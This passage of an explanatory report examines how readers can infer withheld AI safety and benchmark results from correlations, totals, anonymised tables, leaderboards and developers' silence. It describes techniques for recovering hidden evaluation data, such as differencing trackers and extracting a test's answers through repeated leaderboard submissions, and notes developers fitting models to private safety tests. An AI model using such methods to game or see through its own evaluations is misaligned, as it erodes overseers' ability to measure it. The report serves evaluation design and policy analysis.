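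### Two follow-up studies

Predictions that are typically off by a few points can still include serious misses. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) used an error measure that gives large misses more weight. They trained their program, MatrixFormer, to fill in tables using more than a million artificial ones, then tested it on four collections of benchmark scores, including an earlier and smaller BenchPress table with 83 models and 49 benchmarks.

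On the BenchPress table, MatrixFormer used a new model's results on up to 15 benchmarks to predict its other scores. Its error was 0.91 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual spread of scores on a benchmark. An older statistical method had an error of 1.18, hardly better than guessing the average. The test was difficult because many models had no score on some of the 15 chosen benchmarks, which left fewer results to predict from. Even so, the result suggests that a reader who has only patchy public scores will sometimes be badly wrong.

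The same study found much smaller errors in tables with few gaps. For MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, Saha and colleagues had every subject score for 5,452 models. Given scores on 15 subjects, the older method predicted the rest with an error of 0.27 standard deviations, and MatrixFormer with 0.29. Using the formula above, an error of 0.27 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.96. If a developer publishes most of a test's subject scores, a withheld subject score is therefore easier to predict than a withheld score on a separate test. These errors are averages over subjects, though, and the error could be different for a subject on which the developer had deliberately limited the model's knowledge.

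Readers can also use a model's answers to predict its missing scores. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) convert questions and answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They measure how similarly two models answer similar questions, even if the models never received the same ones. They then place models with similar answers close together on a map and predict a missing score from the scores of nearby models.

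They tested this on 45 models and 16 tasks, with about half of the data removed. Matrix completion alone had an average error of 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. Combining it with the answers reduced the error by 28%, to 6.9 points. On a second collection, with 93 models and 18 tasks, the error fell only from 10.5 to 10.0 points. The answers helped more in that collection when there were fewer models or tasks to compare.

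Sample transcripts and public access to a model can therefore help a reader estimate a withheld score, even when neither is related to the withheld test. The reader still needs other models' scores on that test. Most of the public would not have those scores, but an evaluator who has run the test on several developers' models would.

### Biological, cyber and alignment results

General scores predict one another well, but there is little evidence on how well they predict dangerous capabilities. The table of 133 benchmarks includes mathematics, coding, science and instruction following, but not biological misuse. The low average error therefore does not measure how well public scores would predict a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen.

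The table's one general safety benchmark, the safety tests in the OLMES suite, is the hardest to predict from any single other benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median correlation of 0.97 between each benchmark and its closest match. For the safety tests, the closest match was HumanEval, a coding test, with a correlation of 0.62. Predicting the safety scores from HumanEval would leave errors with 78% of the scores' original standard deviation.

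A result that varies little between models can be easy to guess even without a good predictor, because the remaining uncertainty in the formula depends on s as well as r. The safety suite correlated only weakly with HumanEval, yet predicting it from HumanEval gave a median error of 5.8 points. ComplexFuncBench, which tests whether a model can use software tools, had a much stronger correlation with its predictor, at 0.85, but a median error of 11.4 points.

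The very high correlations also call for caution, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos required only five models in common to compare two benchmarks, then picked the best match from all the candidates. With five models, two unrelated tests will show a correlation stronger than 0.88, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, so a search through dozens of candidates will often find one by luck. They report a correlation of 0.99 across five models between a test of office work and a test of web search. They attribute this to all five being frontier models, among which the strongest overall tends to score highest on every test.

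For cyber capabilities, the table includes CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. General capability raises scores on CyberGym, as it does on every benchmark. On the second factor, CyberGym is near the same end as web research and competition mathematics, and opposite several coding tests. A reader might therefore estimate a cyber score better from research and mathematics results than from coding results. However, the factor may partly reflect the age of the benchmarks, because the other tests at CyberGym's end include two mathematics contests from 2026, and several at the opposite end are older.

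Alignment results, such as how often a model deceives its users or tries to avoid oversight, may be even harder to predict. They depend on how the developer trained the model to behave, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily behave better or worse. None of the three prediction studies reports results for tests of either behavior.

Predictions are least accurate when a model's hazard score is out of line with its general scores. If a developer removed hazardous biology from Model X's training data, the model's general scores might imply 67 on the hazard test when its true score is 35. A reader using the 0.9 correlation would wrongly be over 99% sure that the model had crossed the threshold. The same reader would see only a 6% chance that a model with an average public score had crossed it, even if that model had unexpectedly scored 60 on the hazard test.

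A developer has the most reason to withhold the result in the second case, because it could alarm the public or show an attacker which model to use. That result is also the hardest to predict from correlations. An unsurprising result is much easier to predict, so withholding it hides less. A developer that withholds both may therefore give up public scrutiny of the unsurprising results while gaining little secrecy.

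### Working out size and computation from documentation

For facts about how a model was built, readers can often use arithmetic instead of past results. Training a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training adds about four operations per parameter to the two that a finished model needs for each token, because it also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. Anyone who knows two of the quantities can estimate the third.

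A vague statement can still set a limit. Suppose that one document gives a model's training compute as 3 × 10²⁵ operations and another mentions "more than 10 trillion tokens". Then

N < 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹³) = 5 × 10¹¹,

or 500 billion parameters. If the developer had rounded the compute to one significant figure, the true value could be almost 3.5 × 10²⁵, and the limit would rise to about 583 billion. If the reader knew only that compute was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which is the kind of precision that the EU form gives national authorities, the limit would be about 1.7 trillion.

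A lower limit on the number of parameters also sets an upper limit on the amount of training data. If a third document says that the model has at least 100 billion parameters, the model cannot have trained on more than 50 trillion tokens. The reader then has an upper and a lower limit for each quantity, although no document gives an exact value for either.

Many recent models are not dense, so the formula gives only their active parameters, the ones they use for each token. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list DeepSeek-V4-Pro as having 1.6 trillion parameters but using only 49 billion for each token. A limit of 500 billion active parameters would do little to narrow down the total size of a model like that.

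The limit also assumes that the two documents describe the same training run. If the compute figure includes later training on other data, the true number of active parameters is further below the limit. If "10 trillion tokens" describes the dataset before the developer filtered it, the model may have seen fewer tokens, and the limit could be too low.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates training compute even when developers do not disclose it. When it knows the parameters and the data, it counts operations as above. Otherwise, it may multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In an invented example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.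 If the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the estimate would range from 4.7 × 10²⁵ to 7.8 × 10²⁵. For some models, Epoch AI has little evidence except benchmark scores, and infers compute from those.

Each of its estimates carries one of three confidence labels. Under the most confident label, the true value should be within a factor of about three of the estimate 90% of the time. The other two labels allow factors of about ten and thirty. If the example's figure of 3 × 10²⁵ were an estimate with the most confident label instead of a disclosed value, the limit on active parameters could be anywhere from 167 billion to 1.5 trillion. A rival might learn the model's class from that range, but not its design.

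Documentation could in turn improve predictions of withheld scores. BenchPress cannot reliably predict scores for a model that resembles no other in its table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest adding published facts about a model's size, design and training data, so that the program could find similar models before seeing any scores. They have not tested this. If it works, readers could use a new model's documentation as a starting point for guessing its scores, even if the developer publishes no benchmark results.

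## How do totals and anonymised tables reveal the entries behind them?

When a publisher releases totals but withholds the entries behind them, readers can treat the totals as equations that limit the entries' possible values. These limits are certain if the totals are accurate and the reader knows what each one covers, whereas a prediction from other models' scores can always be wrong. Several lessons from statistical databases apply to tables of test results.

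### Getting around a minimum group size

Small-cell disclosure happens when a published total covers so few people or models that it reveals an individual value. A total for one model is that model's result. If a total covers two models, each developer can subtract its own result to get the other's. The obvious protection is to refuse to publish totals for groups below a minimum size.

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that rejecting questions about very small or very large groups almost always fails to prevent differencing, which means subtracting one total from another that covers nearly the same records. Its example is an invented database of 12 university employees. A reader knows that Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors and wants to find out her salary. The database rejects questions about fewer than two people, and also about more than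 ten, because a total for everyone except Dodd would be just as revealing.

The reader asks for the total salary of all five women, $90,000, and then for the total of the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000. Both groups are large enough for their totals to be released, and the $15,000 difference is the salary of Dodd, the fifth woman. The second group is called a tracker.

That tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone in the database. If k is the minimum group size and n is the number of records, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. The total for a forbidden small group C is then

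total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(T) − total(not T).

The first two terms count everyone in C twice and everyone else once. The last two subtract everyone once, leaving the total for C. In the example, the seven men can serve as T. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, the women earn $90,000 and the men alone earn $104,000, so the formula gives Dodd's earnings as $119,000 + $90,000 − $104,000 − $90,000 = $15,000.

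Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have a general tracker and that finding one is usually easy. They concluded that strict limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics without making it secure.

A website that lets visitors filter test results has the same weakness. Suppose it shows the average hazard score for any group of at least two models, and Model X is the only closed model from its country. A visitor could look up the averages for all closed models and for all closed models from other countries, then multiply each average by the number of models in its group. The difference between the two totals is Model X's score. A system card is safer in this respect because its readers cannot choose which totals to see.

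### Limits on a hidden cell

Totals can also narrow down an entry that no subtraction isolates. In a table of counts, let "row" and "column" be the totals for the row and column that meet at a hidden cell, and let "total" be the sum of the whole table. Then

max(0, row + column − total) ≤ cell ≤ min(row, column).

The upper limit holds because a cell cannot be larger than its row or column total. Suppose testers flagged 100 dangerous responses from several models, of which 70 were about hacking and 60 came from Model X. The other models produced 40. Even if all 40 were about hacking, Model X must have produced the other 30 hacking responses. The hidden number of hacking responses from Model X is therefore between 30 and 60.

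Statisticians call these limits on a cell's value the Fréchet bounds. *Bin-CE*, a paper on combining outcomes in medical studies, states them for proportions, where the total is 1. In larger tables with many published totals, a computer can look for cells that have only one possible value. *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of constraints allows. A reader can also generate many complete tables that fit the totals and see which values come up most often. *Random Item Response Data Generation Using a Limited-Information Approach* describes how to build such tables one cell at a time, choosing each value within its bounds.

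### Three unsafe responses among eight systems

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, contains a table with hidden cells. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. MLCommons gave eight AI systems 264 hazardous requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. An ensemble of language models classed each response as safe or unsafe.

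The benchmark publishes overall results for each system and combined results for each hazard, but withholds each system's result on each hazard. For plain requests about violent crimes, the combined unsafe rate is 1.56%. If each system gave one response to each prompt, there were 8 × 24 = 192 responses, and

3 ÷ 192 = 1.5625%.

The judge therefore classed three responses as unsafe. At most three systems can have produced them, so at least five of the eight had none, and no system had more than three out of 24. The total reduces the possible counts for each system from 25 to four. A reader with no reason to suspect one system more than another would put the chance that any given system had none at 62.5% or higher.

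This calculation assumes one response per prompt and does not come from MLCommons. The other published figures support the assumption. All eleven baseline percentages match whole numbers of responses out of 192, and those counts total 234 out of 2,112, the published overall rate of 11.08%. If each system had answered every prompt twice, each percentage would have roughly an even chance of matching a whole number out of 192. All eleven would match only about once in 2,000 times, unless the judge nearly always gave both answers the same verdict.

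The Fréchet formula adds little here. Its lower limit would rise above zero only if one system had produced at least 232 of the 234 unsafe responses. Its upper limit would help for a system with fewer than three unsafe responses in total. A chart in the benchmark shows each system's overall safe-response rate, so a reader could look for such a system.

Outside knowledge could narrow the counts further. A developer whose own system produced all three unsafe responses would know that the other seven systems produced none. Anyone can download and run the eight open-weight systems, and MLCommons chose the plain requests from a public set of about 12,000 practice prompts, so a reader could test the systems on similar requests without using the table. The results would not match exactly, because MLCommons did not pick the prompts at random and does not publish which ones it picked. The hidden jailbreak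 results are harder to reproduce because the jailbreak prompts are private.

### The judge's count and the truth

MLCommons withheld these cells because it could not give them margins of error. A member organisation had suggested publishing such sensitive results only with those margins, and MLCommons adopted the condition. Each hazard had only 24 original prompts, and the judge returns a verdict with no measure of confidence. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the judge passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe when checked against human labels.

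A reader who works out the hidden counts therefore gets the judge's count, not the true number of unsafe responses. The three flagged responses could be false alarms, and the judge could have missed unsafe responses among the other 189. The reader also cannot use the published error rates to correct the count. A judge with those rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but this one flagged only 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks and 11.08% of responses to plain requests. Its false-alarm rate must have been much lower across the benchmark than on the human-labelled sample. MLCommons warns that the judge's errors may vary between attacks, hazards and systems.

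Even with a perfect judge, 24 prompts would be a small sample. A system that gave unsafe responses to one in twenty such requests would have about a 29% chance of giving none in 24. A reader who infers the "none out of 24" result doesn't see the warning that should come with it, and could take the result as proof of safety, which is the mistake MLCommons wanted to prevent.

### Adding a system or publishing more hazards

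A later release could turn these limits into an exact count. If MLCommons added a ninth system, kept everything else the same, and published a combined rate of 3.24% for violent crimes, that would be 7 out of 216 responses. Subtracting the original 3 out of 192 leaves 4 out of 24 for the new system. Rounding both rates to whole percentages would still narrow the new system's count to two, three or four, because the first release would show 2%, which fits three or four responses, and the second would show 3%, which fits six or seven.

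The subtraction works only if the other eight systems' results stay the same. MLCommons plans to change the prompts and the judge in version 1.1, which would prevent the subtraction. But the changes are meant to improve the measurements, and a later release without such changes would be open to the same subtraction.

Publishing more results for the existing systems could cause a similar leak. MLCommons expects to publish each system's results by hazard once it can provide margins of error, but to keep results for indiscriminate weapons combined across systems because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic. If it published a system's results for the other ten hazards and an exact overall rate, readers could work out the eleventh. For example, a system with 30 unsafe responses overall and 26 in the other ten categories would have 4 unsafe responses out of 24 for weapons. To prevent this,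 MLCommons could withhold the result for a second hazard for each system or give the overall result only as a grade.

Repeated totals can leak information even if the entries change each time. *Extracting Association Patterns in Network Communications* studies an anonymous messaging system in which an attacker can see how many messages each user sends and receives in each round, but not who writes to whom. Each round limits the possible pairs, and the attacker combines the rounds to estimate which users communicate. Monthly row and column totals from a benchmark would give readers the same kind of data, but they could combine months only where they expected a system's behaviour to stay similar.

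### Unnamed models in a small industry

Removing names protects people in a census because a description such as "a woman in her forties" fits millions of them. Far fewer companies develop the most advanced AI models. If a report could refer to any of ten models, a reader needs only about 3.3 bits of information to identify the right one. A release month, a country or a rough score might be enough.

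Scores are especially useful for matching. Suppose a report gives an unnamed model's results on a private hazard test and a public science test. A reader can compare the public result with the scores in system cards. Independent testers' scores often differ slightly from developers' scores, so one score may leave several candidates, but two or three together would usually leave fewer.

Developers can infer more than other readers because they recognise their own entries. In an anonymised table of three companies, each company can rule itself out, which leaves two possibilities for every other row. If two of the companies tell each other which rows are theirs, they can identify the third. The same problem could arise with California's planned anonymised reports on safety incidents, since few companies train models large enough for the law to cover. Anyone who had read about an unusual incident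 in the news might be able to identify the developer.

Explaining how systems were selected can also reveal their names. MLCommons names a system only if its licence allows it, and all eight licences did. But *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* explains how MLCommons chose the systems. It started from one company's catalogue of open-weight models, split them into two size classes, ranked each class by downloads over the previous month, and took at most one model per vendor in each class. If a licence had required MLCommons to withhold a name, a reader with the same catalogue and download figures could have repeated the procedure to find the missing model. The procedure is public so that others can check that MLCommons did not pick the systems to suit its conclusions.

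### Rebuilding records from inaccurate totals

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that adding small errors to every total to prevent subtraction does not protect the entries if readers can ask for enough totals. They treated a database as a list of n secret bits, each 0 or 1. A bit could record whether a model failed a particular test question. The reader chooses any set of entries and receives their sum with some error.

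Suppose that no answer is wrong by more than E, and that the reader has asked for the total of every possible set of entries. The reader looks for any list of bits that fits all the answers to within E. The true list fits, so at least one exists. Across the positions where the reader's list has a 1 and the true list has a 0, the reader's list adds up to the number of positions and the true list adds up to zero. Both sums are within E of the same answer, so there are at most 2E such positions. The same argument applies to positions where the reader's list has a 0 and the true list has a 1, so the reader gets at most 4E entries wrong. With 1,000 entries and errors of up to 20, at least 92% of the reconstructed list would be correct.

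A table of 1,000 entries has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so no reader could ask about them all. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical method that needs far fewer questions and recovers most of the entries when the errors are well below √n, where n is the number of entries. For 1,000 entries, √n is about 32. This result later helped inspire differential privacy, which adds random noise in measured amounts.

A single printed table is much less vulnerable. MLCommons' baseline table, with eight systems and eleven hazards, has 88 hidden cells, but its row and column totals give only 18 independent equations. They can determine the values of a few cells or narrow the range of others, but many different tables will fit. The danger is greater when readers can run new queries on the same hidden data, as on a searchable website or a leaderboard.

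### How scores give away a hidden test

A leaderboard ranks models or competitors on a test whose answers are secret. Each score is a total over those answers. On a test with 100 yes-or-no questions, a competitor could submit a set of answers, change one and submit again. If the score rises from 60% to 61%, the new answer is right. After repeating this for each question, 101 submissions in all, the competitor would know every answer.

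The scores of random guesses also leak information about the answers. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of coin-toss answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They reverse every answer in any set that scores below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote across the sets. This final submission would score about 60% on average, or about 79% if they started with 1,000 sets. On new questions, the combined guesses would still be right only half the time.

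Honest developers can cause a weaker version of this problem by keeping only the changes that raise the score. Hardt (2017) points out in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that tuning a model's settings or deciding when to stop training can involve the same feedback. A developer that checks each new version of a model against a private safety test can gradually fit the model to that test, even without training on its questions.

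Some hidden tests have been used this way many times. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition based on visual puzzles, acknowledged that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 independent systems each had an even chance of solving every task, the best would probably score about 69% by luck. Real entries differ in ability and many are related, so this figure does not estimate how inflated the ARC scores were.

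Developers may also choose which score the public sees. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) cites evidence that developers tested up to 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published only the best. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of two points, the highest score would be about four points too high on average. *LLM Olympiad* proposes a sealed exam in which developers submit their final models before the organisers reveal the tasks. This prevents developers from using one score to improve the next submission, but the organisers need a fresh exam each time.

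Testing a model through a company's own servers leaks information more directly. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, notes that the tester has to send the full question, which the company may keep. MLCommons tested only open-weight systems, partly to control who retained its prompts. Truong and colleagues recommend publishing what a benchmark measures and the evidence that it measures this, but keeping its questions, answers and scoring rules private. They would also withhold the method for combining scores, and a reader needs that method to recover Model X's missing score.

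### A leaderboard that reports less

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, divides the hidden answers into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the first part during the competition, and Kaggle uses the second for the final ranking. It also limits how often people can submit and how many digits of each score they see. These measures protect the final ranking, but competitors can still fit their entries to the answers behind the live scores.

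Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a different rule for the live scores:

1. Compare each new submission with the competitor's best published score so far.
2. If it is better by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

With a five-point margin, a competitor who changed one answer out of 100 would see the same score whether the new answer was right or wrong. The coin-tossing method would also usually fail, because it relies on small differences between poor submissions.

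The proof depends on how rarely the displayed score can change. With a five-point margin, it can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. Ten thousand exact scores out of 100 could reveal up to about 67,000 bits of information about the hidden test. Blum and Hardt's argument implies that the Ladder reveals at most about 430 bits over the same number of submissions. If the test is large enough, the proof guarantees that the best displayed score is probably close to the competitor's true best performance. It does not guarantee that every answer stays secret, because recording the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions takes only 100 bits.

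With n hidden answers and k submissions, the Ladder's worst-case error is on the order of (log k ÷ n)^(1/3). Under Kaggle's approach, the error can grow with √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions would multiply √k by 10, but the Ladder's worst-case error by only about 1.26.

Blum and Hardt also tested the Ladder under a deliberate attack. The accuracy of Kaggle's method fell quickly as submissions increased, while the Ladder's scores had only a small bias. They then applied the Ladder to submissions from a real Kaggle competition and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's, with no statistically significant differences. Competitors had done little overfitting in that competition, so the test shows that the Ladder barely changes a ranking that is already sound. It does not show that the Ladder corrects a ranking distorted by overfitting.

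The Ladder has drawbacks for AI evaluation. A developer whose model improves by less than the margin gets no useful feedback, and the public cannot see when a new version gets worse, which a safety regulator would usually want to know. The version that tracks each competitor separately also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter version that tracks each position in the ranking instead, for organisers who cannot make that assumption.

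### Learning what an evaluator tends to test

A developer can also learn which kinds of question an evaluator favours, even if it never sees the same question twice. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 study by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, models this kind of leak with an evaluator that knows about only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator announces its tasks in advance, the developer trains for those and neglects the rest. The developer has reason to prepare more broadly if the evaluator instead chooses tasks at random and keeps them private until after the test.

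That advantage shrinks as the evaluator publishes results and the tasks behind them. Let k be the number of tasks revealed per round, t the number of rounds and F the number of tasks that matter. If the developer starts out with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter to society, the loss from its narrowing focus is at most

4B × kt ÷ (kt + F),

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The loss can never be larger than B, so this limit is useful only while kt is less than a third of F. With 400 tasks, it would cover about 16 rounds at eight tasks per round, or 133 rounds at one. But using one task instead of eight would make the random error in each score almost three times as large. An evaluator has to trade a more reliable score now against a test that stays useful for longer.

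Truong and colleagues ran a simulation based on the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro. The 400 questions covered eight underlying skills, but the evaluator knew about only four. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never changed its mix of tasks, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. If the evaluator regularly added neglected kinds of task, the loss rose at first and then fell.

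The losses in the simulation were small, about 0.006 or less, compared with scores of roughly 0.25 to 0.55 for the developer's strategies. The developer was simulated too, so the experiment supports the predicted pattern but does not measure how much real companies adapt to private tests. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that adding new tasks can be slow. HELM, Stanford's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

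## What do redactions, refusals and silence reveal?

Readers can sometimes infer something about a result from a developer's decision to withhold it. Silence suggests a bad result if the developer would have published a good one, but it is no evidence about the result if the developer would have stayed silent anyway.

### How silence unravels

The economists Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out the extreme case. To see their argument, suppose that a safety test rates every model from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that all five ratings are equally common. Each developer knows its model's rating, can prove it for free, and wants readers to think the model is as safe as possible. If nobody published, readers would assume an average rating of 3. But silence would not last:

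1. Developers with a 4 or 5 publish, because readers would otherwise treat their models as 3s.
2. Readers now know that silent developers have a 1, 2 or 3, and assume an average of 2. Developers with a 3 therefore publish.
3. The silent developers now have a 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 publish.
4. Only developers with a 1 are still silent, and readers know it.

Economists call this process unravelling. By the end, silence is an exact disclosure, since readers know the rating of every developer that published nothing.

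In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may hide any of them or describe them vaguely, but he may not lie. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman hides only very unfavourable information. The buyer treats vague statements the same way. If a developer chooses to say only that its rating is "at least 2", a sceptical reader assumes it is 2. This reasoning doesn't apply to the ranges on the EU's documentation form, because the form sets them and the developer has to tick the same box wherever in the range its true number falls.

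### Why AI developers can stay silent

Unravelling depends on several conditions that AI developers often do not meet. One is that disclosure has no downside for the developer. Publishing a hazard result can help attackers or competitors, which can stop the unravelling early. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 1.2 rating points. Once readers assume that silent developers average 2, a developer with a 3 would gain only one point by publishing. It stays silent, and readers cannot tell its model from one rated 1.

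For silence to reveal a poor result, readers also have to know that the developer ran the test. Suppose instead that publishing is free but half of all developers never ran the test, and readers cannot tell which. Developers that tested and got a 1 or 2 stay silent, and the rest of those that tested publish. Out of every ten developers, five have no result and two are hiding one, so five of the seven silent developers have nothing to hide. Readers would expect a silent developer's model to rate about 2.6, which is why a developer with a 2 prefers to say nothing. If a law required every developer to run the test, readers would know that a silent developer had a result.

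Readers must be able to trust what developers publish. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could ensure this. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might do something similar, although outsiders can't easily check a score on a private test.

Finally, readers can draw conclusions from a missing result only if they and the developer agree on which results are good. A high score on a hacking test might alarm a regulator but attract a customer that wants help finding flaws in its own software. If a developer omits the score, readers may not be able to tell whether it was too high or too low.

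### A test with secret numbers

People may not be sceptical enough of silence, even under ideal conditions. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to another player, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

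Senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they hid depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were too trusting about hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback.

Senders can benefit from hiding low numbers if receivers are even slightly too trusting. For example, if receivers guessed 2.2 when a sender stayed silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 would do better by hiding their numbers. The hidden numbers would average 1.5, so the guesses would be 0.7 too high on average.

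The players knew the possible numbers and that the sender had seen one, so their game was much simpler than reading a system card. Members of the public also get less feedback than the players did. They seldom find out what a missing safety result was, so they have little chance to learn how suspicious to be. A rival that runs its own tests on the same model can learn much faster.

### When almost nobody publishes

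SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released since 2021, The Indian Express reported in October 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%. The firm accepted results on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, dangerous capabilities and several other subjects, but not general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of the models.

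With so few results, a missing one is weak evidence about any particular model. By Bayes' rule,

P(bad result | silence) = P(bad result) × P(silence | bad result) ÷ P(silence).

The probability that a company with a bad result stays silent can't be more than 1, and 826 of the 857 releases, or 96.4%, had no matching result. Silence can therefore multiply the probability of a bad result by at most 1 ÷ 0.964, or about 1.04. A reader who first put that probability at 10% could raise it to no more than 10.4%, even if every company with a bad result had hidden it.

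That limit holds only if the reader has no reason to distinguish the model from the other 856. If one of the nine companies had published most of the 31 results, silence about one of its models would be more informative. Twenty-two of the results became available only after launch, so a reader who drew conclusions on launch day would have been too early for most of them.

The count measures disclosure, not the models' safety. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that companies may have tested privately, and it gives no comparable figures for American developers. It suggests that silence is normal in China partly because binding rules there mostly cover applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish risks based on what a model can do.

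### When a developer breaks its own habit

Silence is stronger evidence when a developer normally publishes. Suppose a company reported a biology test for each of its last ten models and omits it for the eleventh. A reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the result was bad. The reader also thinks that the company would omit a bad result half the time, but a good one only 5% of the time, perhaps because it had retired the test. Then

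P(bad result | silence) = (0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the 5%. If the company often changed its tests and so omitted good results 30% of the time, the probability would be only about 16%.

Comparing a developer with its competitors is less reliable, because each company has its own reporting habits. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three system cards from spring 2025 against the STREAM reporting standard. None of the three gave a sample question from its chemistry and biology benchmarks, so readers could infer nothing about a particular company from that omission. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human experts' scores on a virology test, which OpenAI and Anthropic included in their reports, but it gave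 margins of error for the test, which the other two left out.

Reed and colleagues made the missing comparison themselves, using experts' scores from published research. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on three more. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

Outsiders can sometimes run a missing test themselves. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) complained in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most developers reported either a model's dangerous abilities before safeguards or its behaviour after them, but seldom both. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the ability of four public models with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the questions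 correctly and complied with half of the requests. The other three models complied with fewer than 15%.

A gap in disclosure can be temporary. The same article criticised OpenAI for rating its o3 model "medium" risk while only promising a system card, but OpenAI had published the card on 16 April 2025, three months before the article appeared.

The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind *Evaluation Cards*, says that silence about a safety benchmark "is itself information". Its public database of test results shows missing entries beside the published ones but leaves their scores blank instead of estimating them. This policy is sensible because readers can see when a developer has stopped reporting a test without mistaking a guess for a result.

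### A refusal that gives the answer

If readers can ask questions, as on a searchable website, a refusal may reveal more than silence would. Suppose a publisher holds three scores, each a whole number from 0 to 10, and refuses any question whose answer would let the reader work out one of them exactly. A reader asks for the highest of the three, gets 9, and then asks for the highest of the first two. If that were also 9, the publisher would answer, because the reader still couldn't work out any single score. A refusal therefore tells the reader that the first two scores are both below 9 and the third is 9.

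Suppose a reader knows that the highest of three scores is 9 and asks for the highest of the first two. The publisher refuses to answer if doing so would reveal an individual score. If the answer is 9, the publisher can give it, because either of the first two scores could be the 9 and the third could be anything up to 9. If the answer is lower, such as 7, it would reveal that the third score is 9, so the publisher refuses. Since the publisher refuses only in that case, a reader who knows the rule can infer from the refusal that the third score is 9.

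Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the publisher decide whether to refuse a question without looking at the secret data, using only the questions so far and the answers it has already given. The reader knows these too and could work out (or "simulate") the decision without asking, so a refusal adds no information.

In the example, the publisher would consider every set of three scores whose highest is 9. For some of those sets, answering the second question would expose the third score, so the publisher must refuse to answer even if the true answer is 9.

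This protection makes the system less useful. If all sets of scores are equally likely to begin with, the original rule would let the publisher answer the second question about 70% of the time, while the new rule never does. In return, the reader still puts the chance that the third score is 9 at 37%, the same as after the first answer.

Even the answer that the original rule permitted would have leaked something. Learning that the highest of the first two scores is 9 would lower the chance that the third is also 9 from 37% to 10%. A rule against only exact disclosure allows this, so Kenthapadi and colleagues also defined a stricter test, under which the answers may not greatly change the probability that a secret value lies within a small interval.

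Refusing to publish an average is often safer. Model X's average reveals its missing score because the developer has published the other three, and this is true whatever the four scores are. A developer that withheld the average for this reason would therefore reveal nothing. But withholding an average can reveal information when scores have a minimum and a maximum. If two scores out of 100 average 100, both must be 100, and if they average 0, both must be 0. A developer that withheld the average only in those cases would reveal that the scores were either both 0 or both 100.

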